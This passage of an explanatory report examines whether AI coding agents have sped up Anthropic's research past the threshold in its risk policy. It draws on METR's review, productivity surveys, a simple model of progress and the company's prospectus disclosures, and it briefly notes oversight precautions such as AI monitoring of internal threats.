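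Such reports have been wrong before. In an earlier survey, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of two times. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the survey, started by wunan, did not believe it and cited a 2025 METR trial. Experienced programmers in that trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

More productive researchers also don't speed up progress by the same factor. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the productivity gain from the growth in code. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He called this his own opinion, with which others at METR disagreed. But research also needs computation for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that progress is proportional to the square root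 of labour times computation:

progress = √(labour × computation).

With the same computation, doubling researchers' output makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes four times the output. A speed-up of 1.9 times would require researchers to be about 3.6 times as productive, which is more than Kwa's lower bound and much less than the 12 times that staff reported. Forecasts based on general reasoning about research were too low, while one based on researchers' impressions of their own work would have been too high.

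Some people have revised their forecasts sharply since METR's report. Greenblatt called it a big update towards expecting AI far beyond human ability within one or two years, and Shlegeris put the chance of such AI within a year at about one in three. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, and expects it to lead most internal research by mid-2027. These forecasts rest largely on information about one company and on evidence the forecasters could not see. The forecasters may have overreacted, as the biosecurity forecasters may have after the laboratory trial.

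### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company found it "plausible" that the acceleration had exceeded two overall, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

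METR's statistical interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark data can't establish whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic would probably have had to act in July under a rule that treats a threshold as crossed unless the company can show otherwise, but it could still be waiting under a rule that applies only once the company is convinced of a crossing.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Under its policy, Anthropic compares current progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose factors other than AI had already raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate in late 2025. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate would then be only about 1.6 times the fastest pace without AI help. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that something other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration.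 METR agreed that other causes probably played a large part at first, but thought AI was now the main cause.

Ajeya Cotra, who read both METR's report and the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company's first reply, on 5 November, left this open. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy, wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy and what new precautions it was taking.

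In the 26 October version of the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It gave as its reasons the abilities it expected later models to have and how fast its work was advancing as a whole, not anything it had observed in current models.

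The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Still, the warning came late, since METR dates the faster pace to about October 2025, more than a year earlier.

*Anthropic警示* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that sceptics could see such claims in a prospectus as publicity. Lawyers could also have included them out of caution, because a company that leaves a known danger out of a prospectus risks being sued. But neither motive explains METR's similar finding, since METR took no payment from Anthropic.

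The determination did not require a pause. Anthropic's policy calls for recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and doing ambitious security research. In the prospectus, the company wrote only that it was still evaluating the implications. It was also considering a change to its policy to keep people in control of developing its leading models. Anthropic had disclosed its pretraining delay in October, so the delay was not a response to the determination.

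A longer pause would be expensive. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October prospectus that the company won't slow development on its own. He reads its business plan as depending on AI that improves itself.

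METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic removed them from the public report. The prospectus does not name the models that Anthropic expects to double its pace, or give a date or size for the expected speed-up. Outsiders therefore have no forecast to compare with the result later.
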